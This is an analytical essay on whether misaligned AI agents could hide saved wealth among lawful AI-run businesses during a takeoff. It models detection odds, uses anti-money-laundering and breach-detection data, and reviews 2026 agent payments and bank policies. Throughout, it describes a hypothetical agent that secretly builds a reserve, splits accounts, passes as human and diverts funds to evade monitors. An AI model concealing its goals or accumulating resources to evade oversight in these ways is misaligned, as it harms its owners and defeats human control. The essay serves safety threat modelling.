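An AI with unusual goals could pursue them openly. Suppose Birch's agent wanted every town in the country to have a sundial. It could sell sundial posters, write articles about sundials and ask the owner to give 1 percent of the profits to a sundial charity. Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI too weak to take over the world would usually achieve more this way than by hiding its goals and hoping for absolute power later. If they are right, people would see AIs openly pursuing many unintended goals, and would have less reason to suspect hidden ones.

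However, developers would probably retrain an agent that kept bringing up sundials, since most customers would want them to. As with the early thefts, this would leave the quieter agents in use. An agent could also promote sundials openly while secretly saving for something its owner would never accept. Some of the same writers have therefore suggested paying AIs that reveal goals nobody meant to give them, for instance with a small share of the developer's equity. This might make honesty worthwhile for an AI with modest aims. It would do less to persuade an AI that expected to control far more by waiting, or that did not believe the developer would pay.

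So openness would end camouflage by purpose for the AIs that chose it. For those that stayed quiet, all three kinds would remain.

### AIs that grow rich and stay peaceful

Other writers accept that misaligned AIs such as Birch's agent may become very rich but doubt that this would be a disaster. In human societies, people with different aims mostly trade with one another, because fighting uses up resources and the loser may destroy what the winner hoped to take. On this view, an AI that was much better at business than any human could acquire most of the world's wealth lawfully, and it might lose more than it gained by stealing the rest. It would also want strong property laws to protect its wealth from other AIs.

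The weak point is the assumption that using force will stay unprofitable. For much of history, conquest enriched rulers more than investment did, and war became unprofitable only after industry had made peace more productive and weapons more destructive. AI could change that balance again. If several powerful AIs could easily agree to divide up what people own, people would not be protected by AIs' respect for property if it existed only because seizing property was unprofitable. Kulveit and colleagues would also count it as a loss if people no longer had real influence over the economy, even without violence.

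Camouflage by number or by resemblance can hide an AI's money whatever the money is for, so it would work equally well for an AI with peaceful intentions. The hidden money would be less dangerous, though, and a diversion at Birch would be closer to ordinary embezzlement. If the AI stayed peaceful for good, camouflage by purpose would conceal nothing harmful.

Nobody, possibly not even the AI, could know in advance that it would turn to force. Birch's agent might intend to go on trading lawfully, then change its mind five years later when taking things by force had become easy. A monitor that could read its plans perfectly today would find no plot, because the dangerous purpose would not exist yet. The investigator's problem would then be harder than finding a concealed purpose.

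### Owners who let AIs keep nothing

People might also refuse to let AIs build up their own wealth. If one developer's agents visibly kept a share of what they earned, customers would switch to agents that didn't. Governments would be reluctant to tolerate powerful agents whose money nobody else controlled, even if the law allowed AIs to own property. However, some expect people to accept slightly self-interested AIs once the benefits are large enough, much as companies accept managers who look after themselves. Customer pressure seems stronger than this tolerance while the agents' share is easy to see and rival agents are easy to find, but it would do little about a share that customers couldn't see.

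A firm ban on AIs holding money in their own names would remove most of the camouflage by number for such money, because the discovery of even one account would attract attention. Camouflage by resemblance and by purpose would survive, because neither requires the AI to own anything. An agent that overpays a supplier uses its owner's money, and Birch's reserve has always belonged to Birch. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

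Yet legal ownership still matters, because it makes it hard for the AI to keep the money without risking attention. The agent can make money harder for the owner to take back by moving it out of the business, but the transfer leaves a record that somebody may question. If the money stays in the approved reserve, nobody has a reason to ask about it, but the owner can withdraw it at any time. Birch's owner could empty the account tomorrow to buy a delivery van. To keep looking like Alder's agent, Birch's agent could do little more than warn that a bad season might be coming.

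## The arithmetic of detection as lawful AI agents multiply

Birch's agent is easy to overlook partly because so many honest shops resemble Birch. The four calculations below show how much the number of such shops matters, and what else does. They use assumed numbers, because nobody knows how many misaligned agents there are or how well anyone could check for them. Investigators of money laundering and computer break-ins also look for rare cases among ordinary activity, and their results give some idea of which assumptions are realistic.

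### Learning that an AI runs the account

Suppose a country has 100 million accounts and misaligned AIs control 100 of them. If an investigator picks an account at random, the odds that it is one of the 100 are about 1 to 1 million. Now the investigator learns that an AI runs the account. If AIs run only 1 in 10,000 of the lawful accounts, there are about 10,000 lawful AI-run accounts, and the odds rise 10,000-fold, to about 1 to 100. If AIs run half of the lawful accounts, there are about 50 million, and the odds only double, to about 1 to 500,000.

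These multipliers follow from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability based on evidence. A clue multiplies the odds that an account is misaligned by the share of misaligned accounts that show it, divided by the share of lawful accounts that show it. The multipliers of 10,000 and 2 are upper limits, because they assume the investigator can tell that an AI runs all 100 misaligned accounts. If half of those accounts looked human-run, the multipliers would be 5,000 and 1, and a multiplier of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

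The clue loses most of its value early in a slow takeoff. When the AI-run share of lawful accounts rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the multiplier drops from 10,000 to 100, although people still run 99 percent of the accounts. Going from half of the accounts to all of them only reduces it from 2 to 1. An AI's involvement therefore stops being much of a reason to look more closely long before AIs run most accounts.

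### Searching for rare cases

Investigators then need some other way to pick out the misaligned agents. Suppose again that there are 100 of them, and that a check flags 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful agents. If there are 10,000 lawful agents, the check flags 90 misaligned agents and 100 lawful ones. Its precision, the share of flagged agents that are misaligned, is 90 out of 190, or about 47 percent. If there are a million lawful agents, the same check flags 90 misaligned agents and 10,000 lawful ones, and its precision falls to about 0.9 percent.

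People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a flag by the accuracy of the check and forget how rare its target is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because false alarms among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives.

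Axelsson applied this to a small computer network that logs a million events a day, about 20 of them from break-ins. If a detector caught every break-in and wrongly flagged about 1 innocent event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that everyone would ignore the alarms.

He concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for a detector, and the same is true of the check on AI agents. With a million lawful agents, catching all 100 misaligned ones instead of 90 would raise precision only from 0.9 to 1 percent. To get back to 47 percent, investigators would have to cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01 percent.

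Investigators could run a second check on everything the first one flags. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, 81 misaligned and 100 lawful agents would remain, bringing precision back to 45 percent. In practice, both checks are likely to flag an honest shop with unusual suppliers. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course.

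### If misaligned agents multiply too

Precision fell in this example only because the number of misaligned agents stayed at 100 while the number of lawful ones grew. Axelsson expected something similar in computer networks, because faster computers would log more events and he doubted that break-ins would increase at the same rate. The assumption is more doubtful for AI agents, because misaligned and lawful agents come from the same kind of training. If about 1 agent in 100 were misaligned no matter how many agents people used, a hundred times as many agents would include a hundred times as many misaligned ones. Precision would stay at 47 percent, but investigators would have 19,000 flags to check instead of 190.

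Suppose they have the staff for 190 inspections a year and choose among the flags at random:

| Lawful agents | Misaligned agents | Flags | Precision | Misaligned agents found in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 190 | 47% | 90 of 100 |
| 1 million | 100 | 10,090 | 0.9% | about 2 of 100 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 19,000 | 47% | 90 of 10,000 |

Nearly all the misaligned agents escape inspection in both of the larger economies. But where there are 10,000 of them, investigators find one in almost half of their inspections. That gives them 90 examples a year to learn from and a good case for more staff. Where there are only 100, the same investigators would find one about every seven months, and their superiors might well decide the problem was imaginary. An economy with many misaligned agents is more dangerous, but its people are much more likely to realise they have a problem.

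### How accurate real checks are

Banks often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of their alarms that are false. A rate of 95 percent therefore means that 5 percent of alarms are true (a precision of 5 percent), not that the bank flags 95 percent of its honest customers. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) reports that over 98 percent of money-laundering alarms can be false. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites a range of 95 to 98 percent for systems that apply fixed rules. In that study's test on a real bank's alarms, a machine-learning filter removed 80 percent of the false ones and kept over 90 percent of the true ones. If a bank starts with 970 false alarms and 30 true ones, that leaves 194 false and about 27 true, raising precision from 3 percent to about 12 percent.

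A recent system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, does far better. It looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts have time to investigate only about 100. Of the cases the system selected, 89 percent turned out to be mules, compared with 61 percent under the bank's earlier rules. So screening can be precise even when investigators can check only a tiny fraction of cases, if they start with the most suspicious.

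This precision means that the system misses less obvious cases. In a test on cases that staff had already reviewed, about one mule in five scored too low to trigger an alarm, and nobody knows how many mules were among the customers staff had not reviewed. *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, measured the trade-off on 1.8 million simulated accounts, 1 percent of them criminal. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5 percent of the flags were false. When it flagged enough accounts to find about half of the criminal ones, 73 percent of the flags were false.

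OCBC's system also learned from 1,680 known mules, whereas investigators looking for misaligned AIs' wealth would start with very few confirmed cases, if any. In Project Hertha's tests, software trained on known criminal schemes found 31 percent of the accounts in schemes of a new kind. Software without labelled examples found only 5 percent of them, and 92 to 95 percent of its flags were false. The software flagged 1 percent of all accounts, so random picks would have found about 1 percent of those in the schemes. The experiment left out business accounts, so its figures may not apply to shops like Birch. Still, it looks optimistic to assume that the first tools of this kind would catch 90 percent of misaligned agents and wrongly flag only 1 percent of lawful ones.

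Precision would be lower than even the 5 percent for agents like Birch's, because a check that reads only ledgers must flag both Birch and Alder or neither. If all misaligned agents were like Birch's, investigators would learn nothing from a flag. With 100 of them among a million lawful agents, precision would be 0.01 percent however good the software was.

### From alarms to investigations

Few of the alerts that banks review lead to a known inquiry from law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large American banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and sent the authorities 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of these reports drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. These figures suggest roughly one inquiry for every 600 alerts. Inquiries may undercount the useful reports,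 because the police may use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. The institute also represents banks, which pay for this work.

FinCEN, the US Treasury office that collects suspicious activity reports, received 4.8 million of them in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Thomson Reuters warns that banks' own AI agents could cause a surge in such reports over the next two to four years without making them better. Defenders who use AI to detect more suspicious activity may therefore add to the number of reports they have to search.

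According to FinCEN, bank reports of any kind started only 11.7 percent of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service opened in fiscal 2025, but the main subject already had a report on file in 88.6 percent of the agency's cases. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, estimates that the year's reports started only about 275 of the agency's investigations, and argues for abolishing the reporting law. His estimate covers a single agency and relies on earlier years for the total number of investigations. But FinCEN's percentages suggest that financial records are mostly useful once somebody has another reason to investigate.

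### Few fortunes are large

Investigators could reduce their workload by looking only at large holdings. The third illustration assumes that AI agents' wealth follows a Pareto distribution, which economists often use to describe large fortunes. The number of fortunes above a given size then falls as a fixed power of that size. Suppose the exponent is 1.5 and a million lawful agents each hold at least $10,000. Raising the threshold from $10,000 to $1 million, a factor of 100, divides the number of agents above it by 100 to the power of 1.5, or 1,000. That leaves 1,000 lawful agents, few enough for investigators to read all their files.

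A large population of lawful agents therefore hides small holdings much better than large ones. About 34,000 lawful agents would hold at least as much as Birch's $96,000, but only one would hold $100 million. A misaligned AI can go unnoticed among them if it needs only enough money to rent a few computers, but not if it wants to outspend governments.

A low reporting threshold is of little use. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and FinCEN received 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal 2025. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, an average of 0.44 percent of these reports drew a follow-up, a far lower rate than for reports that banks filed because something looked suspicious.

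A misaligned AI could stay under a high threshold by splitting its fortune. If it had $1 million in 100 accounts of $10,000 each, every account would again be one of about a million. But somebody could come across any of the 100, and if each had an independent 1 percent chance of attracting attention, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. Splitting would help the AI only while investigators could not connect the accounts, which depends on what they know about who owns them.

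A boom in lawful AI businesses has a similar effect on the threshold. If every lawful holding grew tenfold, about 32,000 agents would have more than $1 million, instead of 1,000. Investigators could get back to 1,000 agents by raising the threshold to $10 million. A misaligned AI that still had $1 million would then be well below it, though its money would count for less relative to everyone else's. If its money had grown tenfold too, it would be as conspicuous as before.

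A boom that favoured large AI firms over small ones would be worse for investigators. With an exponent of 1 instead of 1.5, raising the threshold 100-fold would cut the number of agents above it only 100-fold, leaving 10,000 above $1 million. Investigators would have ten times as many files to read for the same total number of agents.

### More months, with a smaller chance in each

The fourth illustration is about how the chance of detection grows over time. The detection hazard, *h*, is the chance per month that somebody notices wealth that has so far gone unnoticed. If *h* stays constant for *T* months, the chance that the wealth goes unnoticed throughout is exp(−*hT*), so the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−*hT*).

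Suppose a fast takeoff lasts six months and the monthly hazard of detection is 0.10, because there are few AI-run accounts to search. The chance of detection over the whole takeoff is then 45 percent. It is also 45 percent in a slow takeoff that lasts 60 months with a monthly hazard of 0.01, because the takeoff is ten times as long and the hazard is one-tenth as high. If the hazard in the slow takeoff is 0.005, the chance falls to 26 percent, and if it is 0.02, the chance rises to 70 percent. A slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one to expose the AI's wealth if it lengthens the available time by a larger factor than it reduces the monthly hazard.

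Records of workplace fraud give some idea of a realistic hazard. Accounting Today reports that a typical case in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' latest study lasted 12 months before detection. If the hazard is constant, it is about 0.058 a month, and 29 percent of frauds should last less than six months and 3 percent more than five years. The actual shares were one-third and 5 percent, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, so a constant hazard is a fair approximation. At 0.058 a month, the chance of detection would be 29 percent in a six-month takeoff and 97 percent in a five-year one.

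This estimate is too optimistic about catching misaligned AIs. The study includes only frauds that somebody eventually found. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees, but Birch has no employees. Without any tips, the monthly hazard would drop to about 0.033, and 86 percent of cases would still be exposed within five years. A bigger problem is that embezzlers have taken money that somebody might miss, while Birch's agent has so far only saved money.

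#### A hazard that changes

The hazard is unlikely to stay constant during a takeoff. Suppose defenders' learning raises it at a monthly rate *g*, while dilution by lawful agents lowers it at a monthly rate *k*. After *t* months, the hazard is its starting value, *h*₀, multiplied by exp((*g* − *k*)*t*). If *g* is greater than *k*, detection becomes almost certain in a long enough takeoff. If *k* is greater, the hazard shrinks fast enough that its total over time stays finite, so the chance of detection never exceeds 1 − exp(−*h*₀/(*k* − *g*)), however long the takeoff lasts.

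In computer security, detection sped up for years but has recently slowed. The security company Mandiant measures how long intruders have been in a network when they are detected. Fixed Intel gives a median of 146 days in 2015 and 10 days in 2023, which corresponds to a rise in the hazard of about 2.8 percent a month. The median then rose to 11 days in 2024 and, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), to 14 days in 2025, which corresponds to a fall in the hazard of about 1.4 percent a month since 2023. Starting from a monthly hazard of 0.02, a rise at the earlier rate would give a 96 percent chance of detection over 60 months. A fall at the more recent rate would give a 56 percent chance over the same period, and the chance would never exceed 76 percent, however long the period.

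The improvement up to 2023 probably overstates how much defenders learned, since intruders who demand a ransom reveal themselves. Quieter intruders go undetected much longer, for an average of 122 days in espionage cases and those involving North Korean IT workers, according to Endigest's summary of Mandiant's report. These workers are a closer match for Birch's agent, because they can do their jobs properly for an employer who does not know their real purpose.

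Dilution among AI agents could be far faster than anything in Mandiant's figures. Suppose that investigators can open only a fixed number of files a year and that the number of lawful agents grows a hundredfold in five years. The hazard would fall to a hundredth of its starting value, which makes *k* about 0.077 a month. If defenders did not improve, a starting hazard of 0.02 would give a 23 percent chance of detection, even if the takeoff never ended. To keep the hazard from falling, defenders would have to become 2.5 times as effective every year. In Mandiant's best years the hazard grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, though that is net of any dilution caused by the growth of computer networks. AI that reads files for the investigators might bring faster progress, as long as it did not also produce too many false alarms for them to handle.

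Some ways of getting caught, such as a supplier's complaint, do not become less likely as lawful agents multiply. If complaints and accidents alone provided a steady hazard of 0.005 a month, they would expose 26 percent of cases in five years, and the ceiling on detection would disappear. The camouflage claim is therefore stronger if people find misaligned wealth mainly by searching for it than if they find it mainly through complaints or accidents. The fraud examiners' figures suggest that such unsought discoveries matter a great deal, at least where people are around to make them.

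Even without dilution, there can be a limit on the share of misaligned AIs that investigators find, because some are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of them are careless and have a hazard of 0.04, while the other half behave like Birch's agent and do nothing noticeable. The average hazard at the start is 0.02, but over 60 months investigators would find 45 percent of the AIs, rather than the 70 percent they would find if every AI had a hazard of 0.02. They would never find more than half, and after the first few years they would find few more, because they would already have found most of the careless ones.

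### Detection is not yet a response

Even after somebody notices a misaligned AI's wealth, the AI still has to be stopped from using it. Banks and police often fail to stop thieves from using stolen money, even when they know about the theft. People reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's rapid response programme in fiscal 2025. The programme's partners froze half of it, and about half of the frozen money went back to the victims.

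The results for criminal money in general are far worse. Europol's *Does crime still pay?* (2016) estimates that authorities in the European Union froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and ultimately confiscated 1.1 percent. *Economic and Financial Crime*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), estimates that authorities worldwide confiscate less than 1 percent of organised crime's proceeds. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, rates more than 80 percent of jurisdictions as low or moderate in their effectiveness at recovering criminal assets (FATF 2025). These percentages are rough because nobody can measure total criminal proceeds directly. But even if the true share confiscated were five times Europol's figure, criminals would keep about 95 percent of their proceeds.

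Slow responses do more damage in a fast takeoff. Suppose investigators need three months to act on a discovery, so anything they find in the last three months of the takeoff is useless. In the six-month takeoff with a monthly hazard of 0.10, the chance of finding the wealth in time falls from 45 percent to 26 percent. In the 60-month takeoff with a hazard of 0.01, it falls only from 45 percent to 43 percent. The extra time helps only if the AI does not realise that anybody is investigating, because an AI like Birch's agent could spend its whole reserve in an afternoon.

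## How far AI agents earn, trade and hold assets in 2026

The examples so far have ranged from twenty AI-run shops to two million. In late 2026 many people let AI help with their money, but there is little sign yet of agents running a business and building up savings, as Alder's agent does.

### What agents do with money

An agent can advise people about their money, spend it for them, control a wallet, or keep what it earns. Companies tend to call most of this "agentic commerce", but Birch's reserve could go unnoticed only among the savings of agents that keep their earnings.

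Heavy users of AI often ask it for financial advice. PYMNTS, a payments news and research company, found that 37 percent of "AI power users" treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances and banking. People who follow the advice move the money themselves, so their bank records look the same as if a friend had advised them.

Agents that pay with a person's money have had a slower start. OpenAI ran a pilot, since withdrawn, that let people buy from retailers without leaving ChatGPT. Walmart said shoppers were three times less likely to complete a purchase there than when they clicked through to its own site, according to Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce*. Walmart did better with its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, where users bought at about 70 percent of the rate on its website. The Spanish bank Santander has made a test payment by AI agent with Mastercard, which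 suggests that the technology works, though it doesn't show that customers want it. These agents spend a person's money on that person's behalf, so nothing builds up under the agent's control.

A wallet gives an agent more independence. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, launched wallets for AI agents in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* advertises that agents can use the wallets to "spend, earn, and trade". Whoever sets up a wallet can cap what the agent spends per transaction or session. Coinbase keeps the private keys, the secret codes that authorise payments, on its own systems, where the AI model never sees them, and automatically blocks transactions it considers high-risk. Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet*, the instructions for using the wallet on Coinbase's blockchain, lists seven things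 an agent can do with it, including setting up a service that charges other agents.

An agent with such a wallet could therefore earn an income, though Coinbase could presumably stop the agent from spending it. The caps limit only the money leaving the wallet, so they would not stop the agent from saving.

The usual statistics count payments, not balances, so it is unclear how many agents keep their earnings. Luna and the fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' November trial all lost money, so they had no earnings to keep.

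### How much money moves

The best-measured payments by agents use x402, a system developed by Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare. When a program requests data from a website, the site replies with a price. The program pays in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar, and then receives the data. The system is named after a "Payment Required" code that web engineers reserved in the 1990s. Hardly anybody used the code because card fees made very small payments pointless. A card payment costs roughly 30 cents to process, while a stablecoin payment can cost a hundredth of a cent.

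*Who Pays the Agent?*, Harvey's report for the cryptocurrency firm Keyrock, counts 176 million of these payments, worth a little over $73 million in total. ForkLog's *Keyrock Identifies Cryptocurrencies as Financial Base for AI Agents* gives the period as May 2025 to April 2026. The average payment was about 41 cents, but the median was between 1 and 10 cents, and 76 percent were below 30 cents. Harvey's example of a typical purchase is a weather report for three cents.

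Birch sells $480,000 worth of posters a year, so all the payments in Harvey's count would equal the annual sales of about 150 shops like Birch.

Even that may be far too high. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* leaves out tests and wash trading, in which people move money between their own accounts to make a market look busy, and finds only $15.0 million in 109.6 million x402 payments up to April 21, 2026, or about 14 cents each. The total is about 30 times Birch's sales. A newer system from the payments company Stripe and its partner Tempo handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks, less than Birch takes in a month. Keyrock wrote its report with Coinbase and Tempo, and Visa helped build the newer system, so neither Keyrock nor Visa had much reason to make the market look small.

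The market is also not clearly growing. In June 2026, the law firm Clifford Chance sponsored a meeting on the regulation of agents' payments. The firm's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records that x402 volumes had fallen considerably, which made participants wonder whether incentives had produced much of the early activity. Some thought that nobody had yet found a use for these payments that would clearly work on a large scale. Others pointed out that an agent is worth running only if it earns more than it costs. Harvey is more optimistic but concedes that the machine economy "just isn't doing commerce yet".

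Some other figures make agents' economic activity look larger than it is. Harvey reports that public directories list more than 104,000 agents. If those agents had made all $73 million of the payments, they would have spent an average of about $700 each in a year, or roughly half a day's takings at Birch. Harvey also says that agents make 37 percent of the transactions from one type of wallet on the Gnosis Chain blockchain, but that is a small market.

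These counts miss a lot. Luna pays with a corporate credit card, and Alder and Birch use ordinary banks, so none of their spending would appear in the x402 figures. Even if agents took over thousands of ordinary shops, the blockchain statistics would barely change.

The small volumes still make it harder for a misaligned AI to hide savings in a cryptocurrency wallet known to belong to an agent. A balance of $96,000 would equal almost a million payments of 10 cents, and anybody looking through agents' wallets would probably notice it. In a bank, the same balance would be one of many similar business reserves, nearly all held by firms that people run. So in 2026, Birch's agent doesn't need lawful agents for cover. It can pass as a human shopkeeper, as long as the bank doesn't find out that an AI runs the account.

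### How American banks reacted in October 2026

Banks had to consider AI agents' use of customer accounts in the autumn of 2026, after Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can carry out tasks online. Some customers gave AI agents their usernames and passwords so that the agents could log in. Four large institutions made their responses public between October 13 and October 20, according to National Law Review.

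JPMorgan Chase acted first. On October 13 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let outside agents such as Muse and Instinct act inside customers' accounts. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* quotes him warning that "there could be thousands" of rogue agents. Customers can still use services such as Plaid to let outside software read their balances, but the software cannot move money or pay bills. Under revised terms that take effect on January 1, 2027, a customer who gives an agent access to an account authorises everything the agent does there.

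Citigroup said on October 16 that outside agents are not allowed to log in to a customer's account or make transactions on its digital platforms. It too lets some approved services read account data.

On the same day Rick Wurster, the chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said that his firm was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents, including Muse, to move clients' money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* gives the number as "tens and twenties", and PYMNTS gives it as dozens. Schwab is building a connection that will let agents look up balances and do research, but not start transactions. It has also launched its own AI assistant, Charley.

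Wells Fargo lets customers use AI agents at their own risk, under terms that took effect on November 24. The bank treats every transaction by an agent as authorised by the customer, accepts no duty to monitor what agents do, and reserves the right to block them.

Morgan Stanley also began blocking outside agents, although it said it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms. Bank of America restricted them too. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money that leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Outside banking, Amazon, Delta and Yelp have also shut agents out.

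The banks acted before anyone had shown that agents were doing much harm. Axios reported on October 22 that some agents had apparently exceeded their users' instructions and that some had contacted banks' call centres. But Gulf News found no confirmed case of a customer losing money, and a banking source said an agent is not necessarily unauthorised if the customer chose to share the password.

#### Protecting customers and protecting deposits

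Banks also had a commercial reason to act. The average checking account pays about 0.1 percent interest, while customers could get between 3.3 and 5 percent elsewhere. An agent could move a household's idle cash to the better rate without the customer doing anything. According to one estimate in National Law Review, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is developing its own tool to move customers' idle cash.

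Banks' fear of losing deposits could make their restrictions on outside agents stricter than security requires. It also makes the restrictions less dependable as a defence against misaligned AI, because banks might welcome these agents as soon as they can charge for access. A pending federal rule on sharing customers' financial data may let them do so.

If they do, agents will have good reasons to move savings around. Alder's $96,000 earns $96 a year at 0.1 percent and would earn about $3,170 at 3.3 percent, so an agent that moved the money would benefit its owner. Once thousands of agents did the same, a large transfer out of a shop's reserve would be a much weaker sign of trouble than it is now.

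### Why an agent with a password looks like the customer

Banks normally identify customers by what they know or have, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. An agent that has both gets the same access as the customer. National Law Review notes that such an agent has no limits of its own and leaves no separate record of its actions. If the agent pays one bill and the customer pays another, the bank's records show two payments by the customer.

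Banks evidently recognise some agents anyway, since Schwab blocks them. The banking source in Gulf News said that banks typically detect and stop transactions by agents that use customers' passwords, whereas IBTimes UK reports that lenders may struggle to tell agents from customers. Both could be true if some agents are much easier to recognise than others. A popular assistant that doesn't try to look human should be among the easier ones.

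Schwab's figure therefore doesn't show how many agents are trying to get in. Suppose Schwab blocks 15 a week. If it recognises nine in ten, about 17 are trying and 2 get through. If it recognises one in a hundred, 1,500 are trying and 1,485 get through. In Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps*, Wurster says the number is low because people aren't using agents in this way. Given how few people wanted to shop through ChatGPT, he may well be right. Schwab could test what share it recognises by sending agents into accounts of its own, much as a developer can plant thefts to test its monitors.

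The speed of the response is the most encouraging part of the episode for people who expect a slow takeoff to expose misaligned wealth. The camouflage argument assumes that lawful agents will fill the economy as AI improves, but several of the largest American banks decided within weeks of Muse's launch not to let this happen in their customers' accounts. If they hold to that decision, there will be far fewer lawful agent-run accounts to search through. Moynihan's rule would also create an obstacle at the most important moment, when Birch's agent tries to rent computers. The agent could still save, because the reserve never leaves the account, but the owner would have to approve the rental payment.

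The camouflage side can reply that a ban removes only the agents the bank recognises. The rest are recorded as people, so a search for AI-run accounts would miss them. A ban may even make this worse if customers who would have disclosed their agents keep quiet instead. Meta is developing a system called Poppy to let companies know when an agent is acting for a customer, but such a signal is of little use if the bank then refuses the agent.

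Under new contract terms at Wells Fargo, and soon at JPMorgan, the customer has authorised whatever the agent does. This makes diversion harder to identify, because whether a payment counts as diversion depends on what the owner authorised. If an agent sent $4,000 to a computing company without telling the owner, the bank could treat the payment as valid and would have less reason to investigate. The owner would have more reason to investigate, having borne the loss, but this helps only if owners read their statements carefully.

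### Who owns the money an agent controls

No legal system in which these banks operate treats an AI as a person who can own property. In the United States, Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying AI legal personhood, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and prohibit AI systems from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts and digital assets.

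Every dollar that an AI controls therefore belongs to a person or an organisation. Statisticians who measured the wealth that AIs own would get zero, even if AIs controlled billions of dollars.

The law is less clear about an agent's power to spend somebody else's money. Participants in the Clifford Chance meeting noted that there is no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. They gave the example of an agent that finds the right product for £202 when the customer has set a limit of £200. Some thought existing law could handle such cases, as it has handled automated trading on financial markets. A large retailer that puts an agent on its site, for instance, is responsible for what the agent does. But Visa suggests that when an agent buys the wrong thing, the blame could fall on the customer, the company running the agent, the developer of the model or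 the merchant.

Human ownership helps investigators even when the owner doesn't know what the AI is planning. A court can order Birch's owner to hand over the reserve. The rule also means that a lawful agent's money should always be traceable to an owner. A wallet with no identifiable owner is therefore worth investigating, however many agents have wallets.

However, the owner's name is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. A rule about control, as in the Ohio bill, would address the problem more directly, but read literally, it would outlaw Alder's agent as well as Birch's. Investigators would have fewer lawful agents to sort through, but only because the rule would ban a useful kind of business.

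### Models are improving faster than commerce

AI agents are far from saturating commerce in 2026. Whether they get there during a takeoff depends on how quickly the models improve, and METR's latest measurements suggest very rapid improvement.

METR measures AI progress by a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model is likely to complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human takes, and most of the tasks are in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have reached 27 hours. At that pace, horizons would grow about tenfold a year and reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in just under two years.

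The trend seems fairly reliable, even if the individual figures are not. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

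If agents' payments also doubled every 3.6 months, starting from Harvey's $73 million a year, they would take just over four years to reach 1 percent of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. Starting from Visa's $15 million, they would take nearly five. Both estimates are rough because they leave out agents that use cards and bank accounts. The assumed growth is also generous, since x402 payments have lately been falling. If the models keep to METR's trend, they could be doing year-long projects well before agents handle a noticeable share of the world's payments.

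Some forecasters expect even less time. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as saying that an intelligence explosion now looks likely in 2027. Cotra said that some evidence, taken naively, implies "extreme superintelligence within a year", though she called for much more and better evidence. If they are right, the takeoff would be fast, or close to it, by the definition used here.

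METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long a model works without supervision, so it doesn't measure how long an agent can be left to run a shop. Much of running a poster shop consists of small problems, and a thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and definite criteria for success. Models do worse at real work, which is messier.

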